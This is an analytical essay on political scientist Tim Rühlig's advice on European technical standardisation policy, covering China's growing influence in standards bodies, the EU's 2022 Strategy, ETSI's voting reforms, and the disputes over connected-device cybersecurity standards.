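# Tim Rühlig's advice on European standardisation policy and the AI Act's standards

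## How European standards work, and why Rühlig sees them as a source of power

Tim Rühlig is a political scientist who studies China's part in setting technical standards and advises European institutions on how to respond. A technical standard, such as USB or Wi-Fi, is a voluntary, agreed specification that makes products safe or able to work together. Most standards are written by engineers from private companies, and for decades few people outside the field paid much attention to them. Rühlig thinks governments now need to pay attention because the ability to shape standards has become a source of state power. The main difficulty his advice addresses is that Europe grew strong in this field under an open, industry-led system, which measures to limit outside influence could damage. The same difficulty now affects the standards for the EU's AI Act, which are the responsibility of JTC 21,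 a joint committee of two European bodies.

Rühlig took his doctorate at Frankfurt University with a thesis on state control in China's foreign policy. He began his research on standards and mobile networks at the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, where he worked from 2018 to 2021, according to *Tim Rühlig*, a profile by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. The Heinrich Böll Foundation published a paper of his on standards policy in 2020. He moved to the German Council on Foreign Relations in September 2021, and from November 2023 to July 2024 he was on secondment to I.D.E.A., the advisory hub of the European Commission's president. By September 2024 he was Senior Analyst for Global China at the EU Institute for Security Studies, the EU's foreign policy research institute.

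Rühlig has also worked with the bodies he advises on. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tim Rühlig*, a biography for his testimony to that congressional body in June 2023, lists him as an observer to the European Commission's high-level forum on standardisation. It also places him on the China Task Force of CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the three private organisations that the EU recognises as makers of European standards. These roles give him access to the people who write standards, and much of his evidence comes from anonymous interviews with them. They also mean he is not a fully detached judge of how useful those bodies are.

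### From a law to a harmonised standard

EU product laws tend to state aims and leave the technical details to others. A baby monitor that sends video over Wi-Fi, for example, falls under the Radio Equipment Directive, the EU law on devices that use radio. The directive sets essential requirements: the monitor must be safe, must not interfere with other radio users and, because it connects to the internet, must protect networks and personal data. The directive does not specify how long a password should be or how the device should encrypt the video.

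To fill that gap, the Commission issues a standardisation request, which formally asks one or more of the European standardisation organisations to write standards for the law. In late summer 2022 it sent the request on cyber security, privacy and fraud to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. It did not send the request to ETSI, where companies are members directly, and this caused a dispute over foreign influence. The organisations can decline a request. If they accept, a technical committee drafts the specification, seeking consensus among engineers who mostly work for companies, and the national members vote on the result.

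The Commission then assesses whether the finished text does what the request asked. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Only this publication gives the text legal weight as a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Authorities then presume that a monitor built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. A manufacturer may ignore the standard and prove compliance another way. But for the security and privacy requirements, the directive then requires an assessment by an independent body, which takes time and money, so most firms have good reason to follow the standard.

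This is why the Commission regards such texts as more than private documents. In *Technical Standardization and Innovation in a Changing Geopolitical Landscape*, Rühlig (2023) describes the Commission's view that harmonised standards are formally voluntary but have nearly the effect of legislation, and that who writes them matters a great deal when they deal with cyber security and privacy. Rühlig did not take a side in that dispute, but used it to illustrate the dilemma.

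### Four dimensions of power

In the abstract of *China, Europe and the New Power Competition over Technical Standards* (2021), Rühlig gives three reasons why states care about standards: the wider contest between China and the United States over key technologies, China's more state-directed approach, and the often overlooked potential of standards themselves as a source of power. He later divided that potential into economic, legal, security and ideational dimensions.

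Economic power is the easiest kind to measure. Many standards contain patented technology, and a company that builds to the standard has to license it. Patent owners must offer licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, but the sums can still be large. Rühlig puts the licensing income of the US chip designer Qualcomm at €5.2 billion in 2017, more than a fifth of its revenue. For Sweden's Ericsson, the share was 3.3%. Companies can also lose money when a rival's standard wins, as Sony lost its investment in the Betamax video format when VHS became the standard. State backing does not guarantee success. China promoted its own standard for third-generation mobile networks and failed, and Chinese observers told Rühlig that Huawei later took the lead partly because it had stayed out of that project.

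Legal power comes mainly through trade law. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade treats international standards as benchmarks, so a country whose product rules depart from them may have to defend the difference. Governments seldom litigate over this, though Rühlig mentions an EU dispute with Mexico over ceramics. He thinks the legal power of standards comes mostly from the possibility of a challenge. When a large economy writes standards into its law, they can also affect products sold elsewhere. IKEA, for instance, compares standards from around the world and builds its furniture to the strictest, because making a different version for each market would cost more.

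His main security example is railway signalling. Digital signalling systems need constant updates and have to work with everything else on the line. A country that builds its railway to Chinese standards can therefore turn only to Chinese state-owned suppliers for maintenance, possibly for decades, and a European manufacturer would have to run a second production line to compete. In his congressional testimony, *Transatlantic tech de-risking from China*, Rühlig (2023) named the Jakarta–Bandung, Abuja–Kaduna, Ethiopia–Djibouti and China–Laos railways as built to Chinese standards. China typically offers the loan and the construction firm together and asks the country to use its standards in return.

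The economics of lock-in is well established, and Garcia-Herrero and Rühlig (2026), in *China*, repeat the argument with the same railway example. How Beijing would use the dependence is less certain. In the Swedish paper, Rühlig wrote that there "might be strings attached" to critical infrastructure built on Chinese standards; in the testimony, he dropped the "might". The railway argument shows a plausible opportunity for coercion, but he gives no example in either passage of China withholding maintenance to get its way. Garcia-Herrero and Rühlig's example of China exploiting dependence is its 2025 export controls on rare earths, which have nothing to do with standards.

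Rühlig leaves a second security argument unresolved. Some observers think a technology's developer knows its flaws best and can exploit them once a standard has spread the technology around the world. Others reply that standard-setting exposes the design to engineers from rival companies, which makes flaws harder to hide.

The ideational dimension concerns values. A standard can put performance ahead of privacy or the reverse, and users come to see the result as normal. Rühlig's example is WAPI, a Chinese alternative to Wi-Fi. He says it performed better than Wi-Fi but protected privacy less well, and that by accepting only Wi-Fi, the international bodies made privacy a norm built into the technology.

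*Geopolitics of ICT standardisation*, a set of webinar slides by Blind, Rühlig and colleagues (2024), gives a more complicated account. In it, Susann Lüdtke, a specialist on China's economy at Würzburg University, describes a trade dispute. China made WAPI mandatory at home and licensed it to a limited number of domestic firms, and foreign companies then had to work with those firms. The United States complained at the WTO, and nearly all foreign companies resisted. China defended WAPI as a remedy for security weaknesses in Wi-Fi. The international decision went to Wi-Fi in 2006. Both accounts can be true, and the choice of standard did settle how much privacy the technology offered. But Lüdtke's account makes it doubtful that anyone rejected WAPI mainly for privacy reasons.

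### Three systems

All states want influence over standards, and their companies compete for it. Rühlig worries about China in particular because, he argues, its system makes it unusually easy to connect a political goal to a technical proposal.

Rühlig describes the European system as a public-private partnership led by the private sector. The state sets the framework and recognises a few organisations as national standards bodies in the member states and three more at European level. Standard-setting is otherwise bottom-up, led by companies and other interested groups, with experts drafting the standards. The system is also hierarchical. A national standard that contradicts a European one loses its validity, and agreements tie the work of CEN and CENELEC to that of the two main international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical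 Commission (IEC).

The United States has no such hierarchy. Almost 300 accredited organisations there write standards that often overlap or contradict each other, and market competition determines which ones prevail. The American National Standards Institute represents the country in ISO and IEC but has no authority over the other organisations. Even so, Rühlig points out that the US government budgeted $1.24 billion in 2023 for its National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does research and promotes American standards. Europe has no equivalent, and he concludes that the American system is more state-led in this respect.

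Ministries and local governments used to write all of China's standards. A law in force since January 2018 added a market tier, in which industry associations and individual companies issue their own. Rühlig calls the result state-centric standard-setting, because state and party bodies steer standards even where companies write them. The associations are formally independent, but Chinese and European practitioners told him of informal guidance. An association's standard gains force mainly when the authorities endorse it or cite it in regulation. *China's rise as a standards power*, from Clingendael, the Dutch institute of international relations, draws the same contrast between a government-led China and an industry-driven West.

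His figures on personnel point the same way, though the state's share depends on which organisations are counted. Private Chinese companies employ just under 28% of the standardisation experts registered in China. In his 2024 slides he puts the share of "state institutions" at 52%, but the more detailed breakdown in the testimony reaches that total only if state-owned companies, industry associations and testing bodies are included along with research institutes and government agencies. Government agencies alone employ about 6%.

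Rühlig acknowledges that in international standards bodies China mostly does what Western companies do, but with the state paying or organising. European firms cover nearly all the cost of sending engineers to meetings, while some Chinese local governments pay companies up to one million renminbi for standards work. Western firms look for allies before a vote, while in China the state helps to organise support. In 2013 it set up a group of ministries, research institutes and companies to coordinate Chinese positions on 5G mobile networks, and almost all Chinese companies later backed a Huawei coding proposal at a meeting in Reno. Rühlig adds that outsiders often overestimate this unity, and that paying for each contribution encourages companies to split one into several.

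### How much influence China has

The usual yardstick is the committee secretariat. Each ISO technical committee or subcommittee has one, held by a member country, which runs the committee's business. China's share of these posts rose from 5% in 2011 to 8.21% in 2018 and 9.4% in 2022. The testimony also has a count by country for May 2023:

| Country | ISO secretariats | IEC secretariats |
|---|---|---|
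| Germany | 131 | 38 |
| United States | 92 | 27 |
| Japan | 81 | 23 |
| France | 80 | 22 |
| China | 78 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 75 | 19 |

Rühlig's reading is that China still trailed the United States and the leading European countries, and adding the two columns puts it last of the six. But China was catching up. The United States had held 119 ISO secretariats a decade earlier, and China took five of the nine new committee leaderships in 2022. *During the "Fourteenth Five-Year Plan" period, China took the lead in formulating* (2025) reported that the growth has continued, with China's market regulator counting 26 new secretariats in international bodies over the 2021–2025 plan period.

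Other measures make China look stronger. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* ranks it as the most active participant across ISO and IEC and describes its rise in leadership posts as surpassing the major Western powers. The ranking agrees with Rühlig's data, in which China sits on more committees than any other country. The claim about leadership posts could be true of the rate of growth, but his 2023 totals do not show China leading in secretariats. In the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency where governments have more say, Chinese organisations submitted 54.4% of all contributions to the standards study groups in 2021. But the number of contributions is a poor guide to success. China proposed a new internet protocol there, which Rühlig believes would have made state control and censorship easier,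 and the proposal failed.

In the testimony, Rühlig calls the spread of Chinese standards through the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, "by far the most concerning development". These standards take hold because a Chinese company builds the railway or the port, without a committee vote, so the counts above don't capture them. He also judged that robust institutions limit China's influence on formal European standards. His greatest concern therefore lies outside the European committees, and tighter rules on who may sit on them would do little to address it.

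Rühlig's advice from before the Commission's 2022 Strategy fits that ranking. *The Shape of Things to Come* (Rühlig, 2021), a report for the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, made fifteen recommendations to European governments, grouped under three dangers: politicisation, a split into rival sets of standards, and Europe's loss of influence. It advised governments to hold a regular "foresight dialogue" on standards within the EU, coordinate with like-minded partners, and insist on transparency and fundamental values as benchmarks. It also advised them to reward the use of international standards in infrastructure projects abroad and to press China for reciprocity while continuing to cooperate with it. Within Europe, it recommended using research funding strategically for standards, providing academic training, and helping small companies and civil society groups take part.

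Nearly all of Rühlig's fifteen recommendations would strengthen Europe or keep China inside the shared system, and none would keep foreign companies out of European standard-setting. In the same report, he asked Beijing to give fair and equal treatment to every company that wants to help write standards in China. Europe would find it harder to make that request once it had begun to restrict foreign companies itself.

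## The 2022 Strategy and the dispute over non-European companies

The European Commission presented its Strategy on 2 February 2022, and Rühlig published his assessment the next day. In *The Rise of Tech Standards Foreign Policy* (2022), an online commentary for the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), he called the Strategy promising because it added strategic direction from above while keeping standard-setting bottom-up.

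The main new strategic element in *An EU Strategy on Standardisation* (2022) was a high-level forum. The Commission planned to bring together member states, standards bodies, industry, civil society and academia to set priorities and coordinate European positions abroad. It also named six areas where it wanted standards urgently, including chip security, clean hydrogen and the recycling of critical raw materials. Rühlig liked that the Commission would use the forum to state its preferences, and that the people who write standards would use it to report their experience and concerns. He also expected the forum to put pressure on national governments, which would have to accept the Commission's priorities or come up with their own. This mattered because national standards bodies, not the European organisations, represent Europe in international standard-setting. He called on Germany, the strongest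 member state in this field, to follow the Commission's lead.

### Four warnings

Along with his praise, Rühlig gave four warnings, most of which the Commission's own text supports. One was that the Commission promised no significant new money. The United States and China were both putting public funds into standards, while European companies were cutting back their international work because of the cost. The Commission mentioned financing for the urgent standards and for projects in some African countries, but gave no sums. Rühlig added that the Commission had long supported a larger role for small companies and civil society groups without finding the money for it.

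Rühlig also found the plans for faster standard-setting vague. The Commission promised to set "clear targets" for every step, together with the European standardisation organisations, but the Strategy contains none. It also does not mention the "HAS consultants", whom he regarded as the main cause of delay. These outside experts check for the Commission whether a harmonised standard conforms to EU law before its reference appears in the Official Journal.

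Figures from ETSI support him on this, though ETSI is not neutral. In a 2024 report to European radio regulators, ETSI counted an average of 367 days between its publication of six radio standards and their citation in the Official Journal in October 2023. That period covers the Commission's whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much of the delay the consultants caused. ETSI also complained that waiting for the consultants' assessments during drafting had added almost a year in the worst case, and it asked for answers within a set period, such as 30 days.

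Rühlig worried most about the "excellence hub", which was to pool the expertise on standards scattered across the Commission and EU agencies. He thought it could be of enormous benefit, but that it could also grow into an agency that writes common specifications, the technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself, in place of standards from CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Europe would then have a parallel system that partly copied China's. He doubted that this could work, because the EU has nothing like the Chinese party-state's control over the economy and research.

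The worry had a basis in the text. The Commission described common specifications as a fallback for cases where harmonised standards are missing or insufficient, but it also gave the hub the job of supplying the expertise to write them. Several EU laws already allowed such specifications, and the Commission had proposed the same power in others, including the AI Act. It gave a late standard as one example of when it might use the power. As long as harmonised standards are slow, the Commission therefore has a reason to write its own specifications with the hub's help.

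### Who votes in the three organisations

Along with the Strategy, the Commission proposed an amendment to Regulation 1025/2012, the law that governs European standardisation. The Commission's complaint was mainly about ETSI, where it said some multinationals had "acquired more votes than the bodies that represent the entire stakeholder community".

Rühlig wrote that CEN and CENELEC "provide one vote to industry from each member state". ETSI gives votes to companies as well as national bodies and weights them by membership fee, which favours large companies. Stronger national bodies would therefore reduce the influence of American and Asian technology giants.

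This is broadly right, but the organisations' rules are more complicated. In CEN and CENELEC, national bodies vote, and they are supposed to represent consumers and other groups as well as industry. Countries also do not have an equal say, because the final decision in a disputed case is made by weighted vote.

The difference is larger for ETSI, which had two main kinds of vote. Under its pre-reform directives (ETSI 2021), a member's vote on most matters, such as priorities in the work programme, carried a weight equal to the number of fee units it paid. A small company paid one unit, while a company with more than €8 billion in annual turnover from electronic communications paid 45, as many as the telecoms administration of a country with a GDP above €800 billion.

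But ETSI adopted and withdrew European standards, including harmonised ones, by a vote of countries. Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom each had 29 votes, and Malta had 3. A proposal needed 71% of the votes cast. ETSI then counted the votes of the EU countries and their partners in the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) separately, and that count decided whether the standard took effect in those countries.

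Even before the reform, foreign companies could not use their fee-based votes to push a harmonised standard through against the national bodies. They had more influence earlier, when ETSI set its priorities and its technical committees chose and drafted the work. The Commission did not explain this in the Strategy, and neither did Rühlig in his commentary.

### What the amendment changed

The amendment met little resistance. The European Parliament's internal market committee backed it by 43 votes to 1 in July 2022, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament stresses inclusive dimension of standardisation strategy*. It became law that December as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022) and has applied since 9 July 2023. The Commission may now send standardisation requests only to an organisation that leaves three kinds of decision exclusively to national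 standards bodies:

- whether to accept or refuse a standardisation request;
- whether to accept the new work items needed to fulfil it;
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards.

The list does not include drafting, and the preamble states that the change should not affect the "important role played by the broader stakeholder base in preparing effective standards". Non-European companies can therefore still propose text, send engineers to a technical committee and argue for their solutions.

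The table compares ETSI's practice before the change with the procedure in its guide for national bodies (ETSI, 2023). The national bodies that now decide come from the European Economic Area (EEA), the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

| Step | ETSI before the change | ETSI since July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a request | Director-General, on ETSI's behalf | Vote of EEA national bodies |
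| Opening a work item | Technical committee | Technical committee creates it, EEA national bodies adopt it |
| Drafting | Technical committee | Technical committee |
| Adopting the standard | Vote by country, with a separate count for the EU and EFTA | Vote of EEA national bodies |

In his 2023 paper, Rühlig wrote that the amendment suggested foreign companies "should effectively be banned from being included in the development" of harmonised standards. He was describing the Commission's proposal, which he had consulted in August 2022, and his description is wrong for the law that was finally adopted.

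Rühlig's reading was also too strong for the proposal. Gwenole Cozigou, the Commission official responsible for standardisation, told Parliament in June 2022 that the changes were "limited" and concerned the decision stage, where "Europe decides". But Rühlig wasn't alone in his reading. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to preserve integrity of European standardisation system* reports that Beata Mazurek, a Polish member, expressed surprise at the same hearing that the Commission would exclude participants from outside the EU from the discussions. The Strategy may have encouraged this reading with its demand that national bodies hold the decision-making power "in each stage of the development" of a requested standard, which is easy to take for control over the drafting.

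Companies had no votes in CEN and CENELEC. The members that lost power there were national bodies from outside the EEA, such as those of the United Kingdom and Turkey. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, the two organisations now count votes on requested standards twice, once for all members and once for EEA members alone. If the full membership approves a text but the EEA members reject it, the technical committee looks for a compromise. If it finds none, the EEA members decide.

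The new rule also caused some delay. The Commission declined to cite five ETSI standards, for equipment such as mobile base stations and air traffic control systems, because the national votes on them had begun under the old procedure, before July 2023. ETSI had to let the national bodies that had not voted do so afterwards, and in mid-2024 it was still waiting for the citations.

Critics feared more serious damage. Bauer, Erixon and colleagues (2023), economists at the Brussels think tank ECIPE, wrote that in seeking more control the EU "risks killing the goose that lays the golden egg". That description would be fair if foreign companies stopped sending their engineers once they had lost their say in the decisions. There is no sign of a general exodus. ETSI still has more than 900 member organisations in 64 countries, according to Help Net Security's *EU cybersecurity standards are at risk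 if supplier ban passes*, though membership is weak evidence of how much each organisation contributes.

A ban like the one Rühlig described reached the EU's legislative agenda only later, and it would cover a narrower group. The proposed Cybersecurity Act 2 would bar "high-risk suppliers" from developing, assessing and deciding on European cybersecurity standards, and from consultations on them. The Commission would designate these suppliers because of security risks, so being based outside Europe would not be enough for designation.

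Germany's DIN (2026) accepts the aim of dealing with such risks but discusses the clause under the heading of unnecessary barriers. ETSI wants restrictions to be decided case by case. According to Page's *ETSI pushes back on EU plan to freeze out 'high-risk' players* (2026), it argues that the United States had to soften similar limits on Chinese companies in telecoms standards to avoid splitting the global process. The bill was still before the legislators in July 2026, when Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States' Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) described governments' doubts about whether the EU has the power to exclude suppliers.

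### The Radio Equipment Directive case

The Commission acted on its concern about ETSI before the amendment was in place. In June 2022 Cozigou told Parliament about a recent "back door" blockage connected with the Radio Equipment Directive. Late that summer the Commission left ETSI out of its request for standards on connected devices such as baby monitors.

People in the field would have expected the work to go to ETSI's technical committee on cyber security. Companies from outside Europe had a strong presence there, and Rühlig notes that representatives of American and Chinese companies were part of the technical leadership in the relevant ETSI bodies. He writes that the Commission was "supposedly" worried about foreign companies, especially Huawei, with "supposedly" indicating that he is inferring the motive.

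Commission officials defended the decision to him by citing the near-legal force of such standards and the sensitivity of the subject. His interviewees from standards organisations and industry replied that standard-setting is cooperative, that engineers judge proposals on technical grounds, and that the system is strong because it stays out of politics. They also cited ETSI's worldwide reputation for being inclusive and transparent. Both sides had a point, and they were partly addressing different questions, since a committee can judge every proposal on its technical merits and still produce a text on which EU law depends.

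Governments were also divided. Rühlig found Sweden largely sceptical because it feared the existing system could be dismantled. Many German officials were sceptical too, but their new government supported the Commission, so he called Germany "somewhat ambivalent". Dutch officials appeared united behind the Commission.

Rühlig took no side in the dispute, but he favoured stronger national bodies, which his commentary had counted among the Strategy's improvements. He gave no verdict on bypassing ETSI altogether, which goes much further than giving national bodies the final vote inside it.

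The outcome supports neither side fully. CEN and CENELEC wrote three standards, the EN 18031 series, and the Commission had to move their deadline from September 2023 to June 2024. The Commission could not cite ETSI's 2020 standard for consumer devices, which Japan and India had adopted nationally, because it had not sent the request to ETSI. But ETSI's cyber security committee, which had foreign members, contributed to the CEN and CENELEC work, so its expertise could still influence the text.

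*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) cited all three standards, but with restrictions. The standards allowed manufacturers to let users do without a password, which the Commission thought left devices open to intruders. Some of the permitted access controls for toys and childcare devices might not work with parental control. For equipment that handles money, the Commission found that none of the listed methods of securing updates was sufficient alone. A baby monitor that works without a password therefore gets no presumption of conformity, even if it meets the standard in full.

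Moving the work away from ETSI did not by itself give the Commission the standards it wanted. It is impossible to know whether ETSI would have done better, and nothing in the decision links the standards' weaknesses to the presence or absence of foreign companies. Manufacturers had about six months to adapt, because the requirements applied from 1 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024*.

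The arrangement was also temporary. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 16.2.2026 repealing Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2026) ends these radio equipment rules on 11 December 2027, when the broader Cyber Resilience Act replaces them. The European Commission sent its February 2025 standardisation request for that law to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI together. ETSI had put the new voting rules into effect by then, which may be why the Commission was willing to include it again.

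## The recommendations of 2023 and the objections to them

Rühlig's 2023 paper for the Swedish Entrepreneurship Forum, a research network, opens with the quarrel over ETSI and ends with six recommendations. That June, he made sixteen in his testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In most of them, he asked for money, expertise or coordination. As in his 2021 report, none would keep a company out of a European committee because of where it is based.

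### The case against standing aside

Rühlig accepts much of the criticism of the 2022 Strategy. If committees start to judge proposals by their country of origin, they will sometimes pick the worse technology. If rival blocs then adopt rival standards, manufacturers have to accept a smaller market or run several production lines. Either way, they have less to spend on research. He thinks Sweden, a small exporting economy, has reason to worry about both risks.

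Rühlig answers that standards are already political. In 2021 the Central Committee of China's Communist Party endorsed a national plan for standards, and a US Senate bill included a requirement that the secretary of state assess Chinese influence in standards bodies. Europe cannot avoid this contest by refusing to take part, and Rühlig expects that it could be harmed by it if it stays passive.

The premise is well supported, but it only partly supports the conclusion. It shows that doing nothing is harmful, but not that any given measure would do more to reduce that harm than to increase the politicisation Rühlig fears. He names two events from 2020 that alarmed Europe, and they support different conclusions. When the EU considered new standards for lithium batteries, it found that China was already ahead. Earlier planning and more research money would help with that. The other was the Chinese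 proposal for a new internet protocol, which failed under the existing system.

Rühlig told the commission that experts from companies based in China contribute to around 40 technical committees in CEN and CENELEC, including work on cyber security and AI, and that this is "not necessarily alarming". Non-European companies can take part only through national delegations, the committees seek consensus, and EU law requires them to involve small firms, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups. This testimony further weakens the case for exclusion, though his argument does support helping Europeans do better in the committees.

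### What he recommended

Rühlig wanted companies, standards bodies and ministries to take an active part in the Commission's high-level forum, and governments to set up similar forums at home. This would require little beyond people's time. In a 2023 comment for DGAP on the new American standards strategy, he reported that the German economics ministry had already created such a forum. He thought the EU was ahead of the United States, whose strategy included only vague language about better communication between government and industry.

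He also advised Europe to coordinate with like-minded states, mainly through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. In the paper he wanted the EU and the US to exchange information about troubling Chinese proposals, leave the writing of standards to industry and keep their expectations low. In the testimony he was more ambitious, proposing that they jointly back particular international standards, cite the same ones in their laws, and explore coordination with Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand.

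His model was a joint statement from the council's meeting in Luleå, Sweden, which supported international standards for charging heavy electric vehicles. He expected it to help against Super-Chaoji, a rival standard that China and Japan were developing together. Japan, a partner in his plan, was therefore also a competitor in his best example. Political allies can be industrial rivals, which is a good reason for the paper's low expectations.

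The DGAP comment gives more reasons. The council's often-cited mechanism for sharing information on standards was "just an agreement to exchange emails" when one side thought it useful. The EU and the United States do not agree on what counts as an international standard, which would make it hard to cite the same ones in law. Rühlig also warned that the American strategy was part of a wider economic security agenda, under which Washington could restrict access for Europeans too.

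European policy also caused friction with the United States. In oral answers transcribed in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Europe, the United States, and Relations with China* (2023), Rühlig said that the EU's limits on non-European companies in ETSI were aimed mainly at Chinese multinationals but also affected American ones.

Shotaro Nagino would take coordination further. In the German Marshall Fund's *Technology Standards as Foreign Policy* (2026), he argues that the United States, Japan and Europe should, when necessary, develop ways to "reject or counter" standards that harm their interests. Rühlig's 2023 recommendations include no such mechanism.

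His third recommendation was to invest in knowledge. He thinks officials make policy with a limited understanding of standards, while the engineers who write them know little about China's political aims. He proposed a "standards tracker" to combine both kinds of expertise, but did not say who should run it or what it would cost. At the commission's hearing he said that an American government study had mapped Chinese influence mostly in two organisations, and that researchers should now work with people from industry to map it technology by technology. Members of Digital Power China, a project he took part in, were trying to do some of this, so he was also recommending more work in his own field.

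In the testimony he also proposed a register of standards projects that matter for national security, possibly at NATO, and a list of committee leadership posts about to fall vacant. He wants allies to fill more of these posts because a committee's leaders influence which parts of a technology it standardises and when it discusses each proposal. As evidence, Rühlig cites figures for 2019 and 2020 showing that China had recommended half of the standards published by working groups with a Chinese secretariat, against about a quarter overall. The gap may reflect this influence, but countries also tend to seek secretariats in fields where their companies are already active, which could produce the same pattern without any bias.

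Rühlig's recommendation closest to AI policy was to make human rights a criterion for standards, "at least in strategic sectors such as artificial intelligence". He proposed that the EU encourage standards organisations and industry consortia to commit to basic human rights, and support civil society groups so that they could take part. He pointed to the Internet Research Task Force, which already had human rights guidelines. In the testimony he added that the EU's ethical guidelines for AI would have to become standards to be effective. EU officials admitted to him that Europe might fail at this because few Europeans took part in international AI standardisation.

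This commitment would be hard to apply because Rühlig does not say who would decide that a proposal violates a right, or what a committee should then do with the proposal. An organisation could easily announce such a commitment and carry on as before.

Rühlig advised Europe to keep cooperating with China, but on condition that China reform further and comply with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. In his testimony, he proposed a simple sanctions mechanism for countries that fail to report their technical standards to the WTO. He also warned against copying Chinese methods. China's Supreme Court had threatened companies with high penalties if they took disputes over patents in standards to courts outside China. Rühlig wanted the EU and the United States to challenge this at the WTO and prepare defensive measures, but not to issue similar threats.

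Rühlig opposed a general pushback against China because he thought that a China shut out of existing bodies would build its own. The first of a planned series of China-based industry alliances opened in Shenzhen in September 2022 to work on wireless networks, and he had heard rumours of at least five more. When a commissioner suggested at the hearing that the world was heading for separate blocs based on values, Rühlig said he was "concerned that I have to somewhat agree". He still wanted to bring China in, partly because countries in the Global South do not want to choose a side, but on terms that Europe and the United States would define in advance.

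If cooperation is as necessary as Rühlig says, Beijing has little reason to believe that Europe would end it, which weakens the bargain. The threat is more credible for individual projects than for China's participation in ISO or the IEC.

The last of the six recommendations would cost the most. Rühlig wanted governments to pay for academic training and to require publicly funded research projects to produce proposals for standards. He also suggested subsidies or tax relief for small firms, which face membership fees, staff costs and travel to meetings over months or years. He advised companies to look for experience with standards when they hire. He did not give a total cost. In the testimony he offered five criteria for spending the money: whether a standard would prevent lock-in, serve several industries, affect national security, raise ethical questions or support regulation. AI standards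 could meet all five, so the criteria would do little to narrow the choice in a field where demand for money is likely to be high.

### What the testimony changed

The six recommendations leave out infrastructure abroad, although Rühlig considers the spread of Chinese standards through Belt and Road projects the most worrying development. The testimony returns to his 2021 advice that the EU and the United States should favour international standards in all their infrastructure financing, including through the G7. Where no international standard exists, he wants them to work with local partners on a solution that does not tie the country to one supplier. This is one of his best-targeted proposals, because it deals with the railways and ports where he sees the danger. But it would work only if Western governments offered enough money to compete with Chinese loans, and he does not estimate how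 much that would take.

He also came to put more emphasis on the role of the state. In the paper he had written that standard-setting "needs to remain in the private domain", but in the testimony he called it naive to expect standards bodies to protect national security without more state representatives. He also asked for larger public budgets to recruit people with the technical skills. He reasons that companies have no mandate to defend national security, and the DGAP comment adds that neither American nor European industry sees resisting Chinese influence as a priority.

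Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, who testified beside him, saw less need for this. She preferred to give companies incentives to work on important technologies, "without necessarily inviting government officials to duke it out at these meetings". Rühlig has a point that companies will not look after interests nobody pays them to defend. But the more officials Europe and America send, the harder it becomes for them to object to China's. His proposal is easier to justify if it covers only the few standards with military or intelligence relevance, and he says that most standards have none.

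### Jonsson's reply

Rühlig's Swedish paper appeared with a reply by Håkan Jonsson, a partner at the Swedish firm Hallvarsson & Halvarsson. Jonsson praised the paper and shared some of Rühlig's worries about China. He also agreed that people pay too little attention to standards. He found that in 2009 Sweden's business daily *Dagens Industri* had 540 articles mentioning design and two mentioning standardisation.

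He doubted that Europe needed to change course and advised it to "just keep going". In his view, Europe became the world's most efficient standard-setter while it was unifying its own market. Rules that many European countries have negotiated with one another are easy for others to adopt, because the negotiations have already reconciled the differences between legal traditions. China and other countries copied EU laws on hazardous substances and electronic waste, and many copied the EU's data protection law. He argued that Europe does far worse when it sets out to lead the world or to press its values on others through trade deals, and he feared that a strong focus on China would tempt it to do so.

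Jonsson, a declared opponent of politicisation, holds that politicians should shape the framework for standards but never their content. He thought the 2022 Strategy had in several ways moved in the wrong direction. Yet he supported the Commission's most disputed step, its choice of CEN and CENELEC for the radio equipment standards, because it concerned the standardisation system. He would have objected only if the Commission had asked for specific technical solutions.

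His historical examples are more convincing for laws than for standards. Other countries copied the laws he lists because they wanted access to the European market or thought the policy sound. Neither motive helps Europe when a Chinese bank finances a railway in Africa or Asia and Chinese standards come with the loan. He also gives no example of a failed European attempt to lead.

Jonsson's distinction between framework and content is useful but hard to maintain. EU laws already contain political aims such as privacy, and the Commission has to judge whether a standard meets them. Its 2025 restriction on connected devices without passwords ruled out one solution without prescribing which to use.

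Rühlig answered such critics in his paper, though he was addressing Swedish sceptics in general. He called their defence of the existing system well grounded but said they were slow to acknowledge geopolitical risks. A stronger answer comes from his account of the system's history, in which industry came to lead international standard-setting because the two most influential powers, Europe and the United States, both had industry-led systems at home. Jonsson's examples of success come from that period, so they are a weaker guide to a time when China works differently. How much weaker depends on the extent of China's influence, which was still limited in the formal bodies in 2023.

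Rühlig and Jonsson disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and Jonsson wrote that his analysis differed only "slightly" from Rühlig's. A forum, research funding and support for small firms are all part of the framework. They conflict most clearly over the human rights criterion, which would give committees a reason to reject a technically good proposal.

### What became of the advice

The high-level forum, which started in January 2023, has lasted, and its working groups have regularly produced reports. CEN-CENELEC's *The reports of three HLF workstreams are now available* (2024) lists recommendations on wind power, data interoperability and critical raw materials, and a later group dealt with how European and international standards fit together. The European Commission (2025) says it took the forum's advice into account in its yearly work programme for standards. Small Business Standards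 (2024), which represents small firms and led one of the groups, said the forum had had a positive impact and asked the Commission to renew its mandate beyond 2025.

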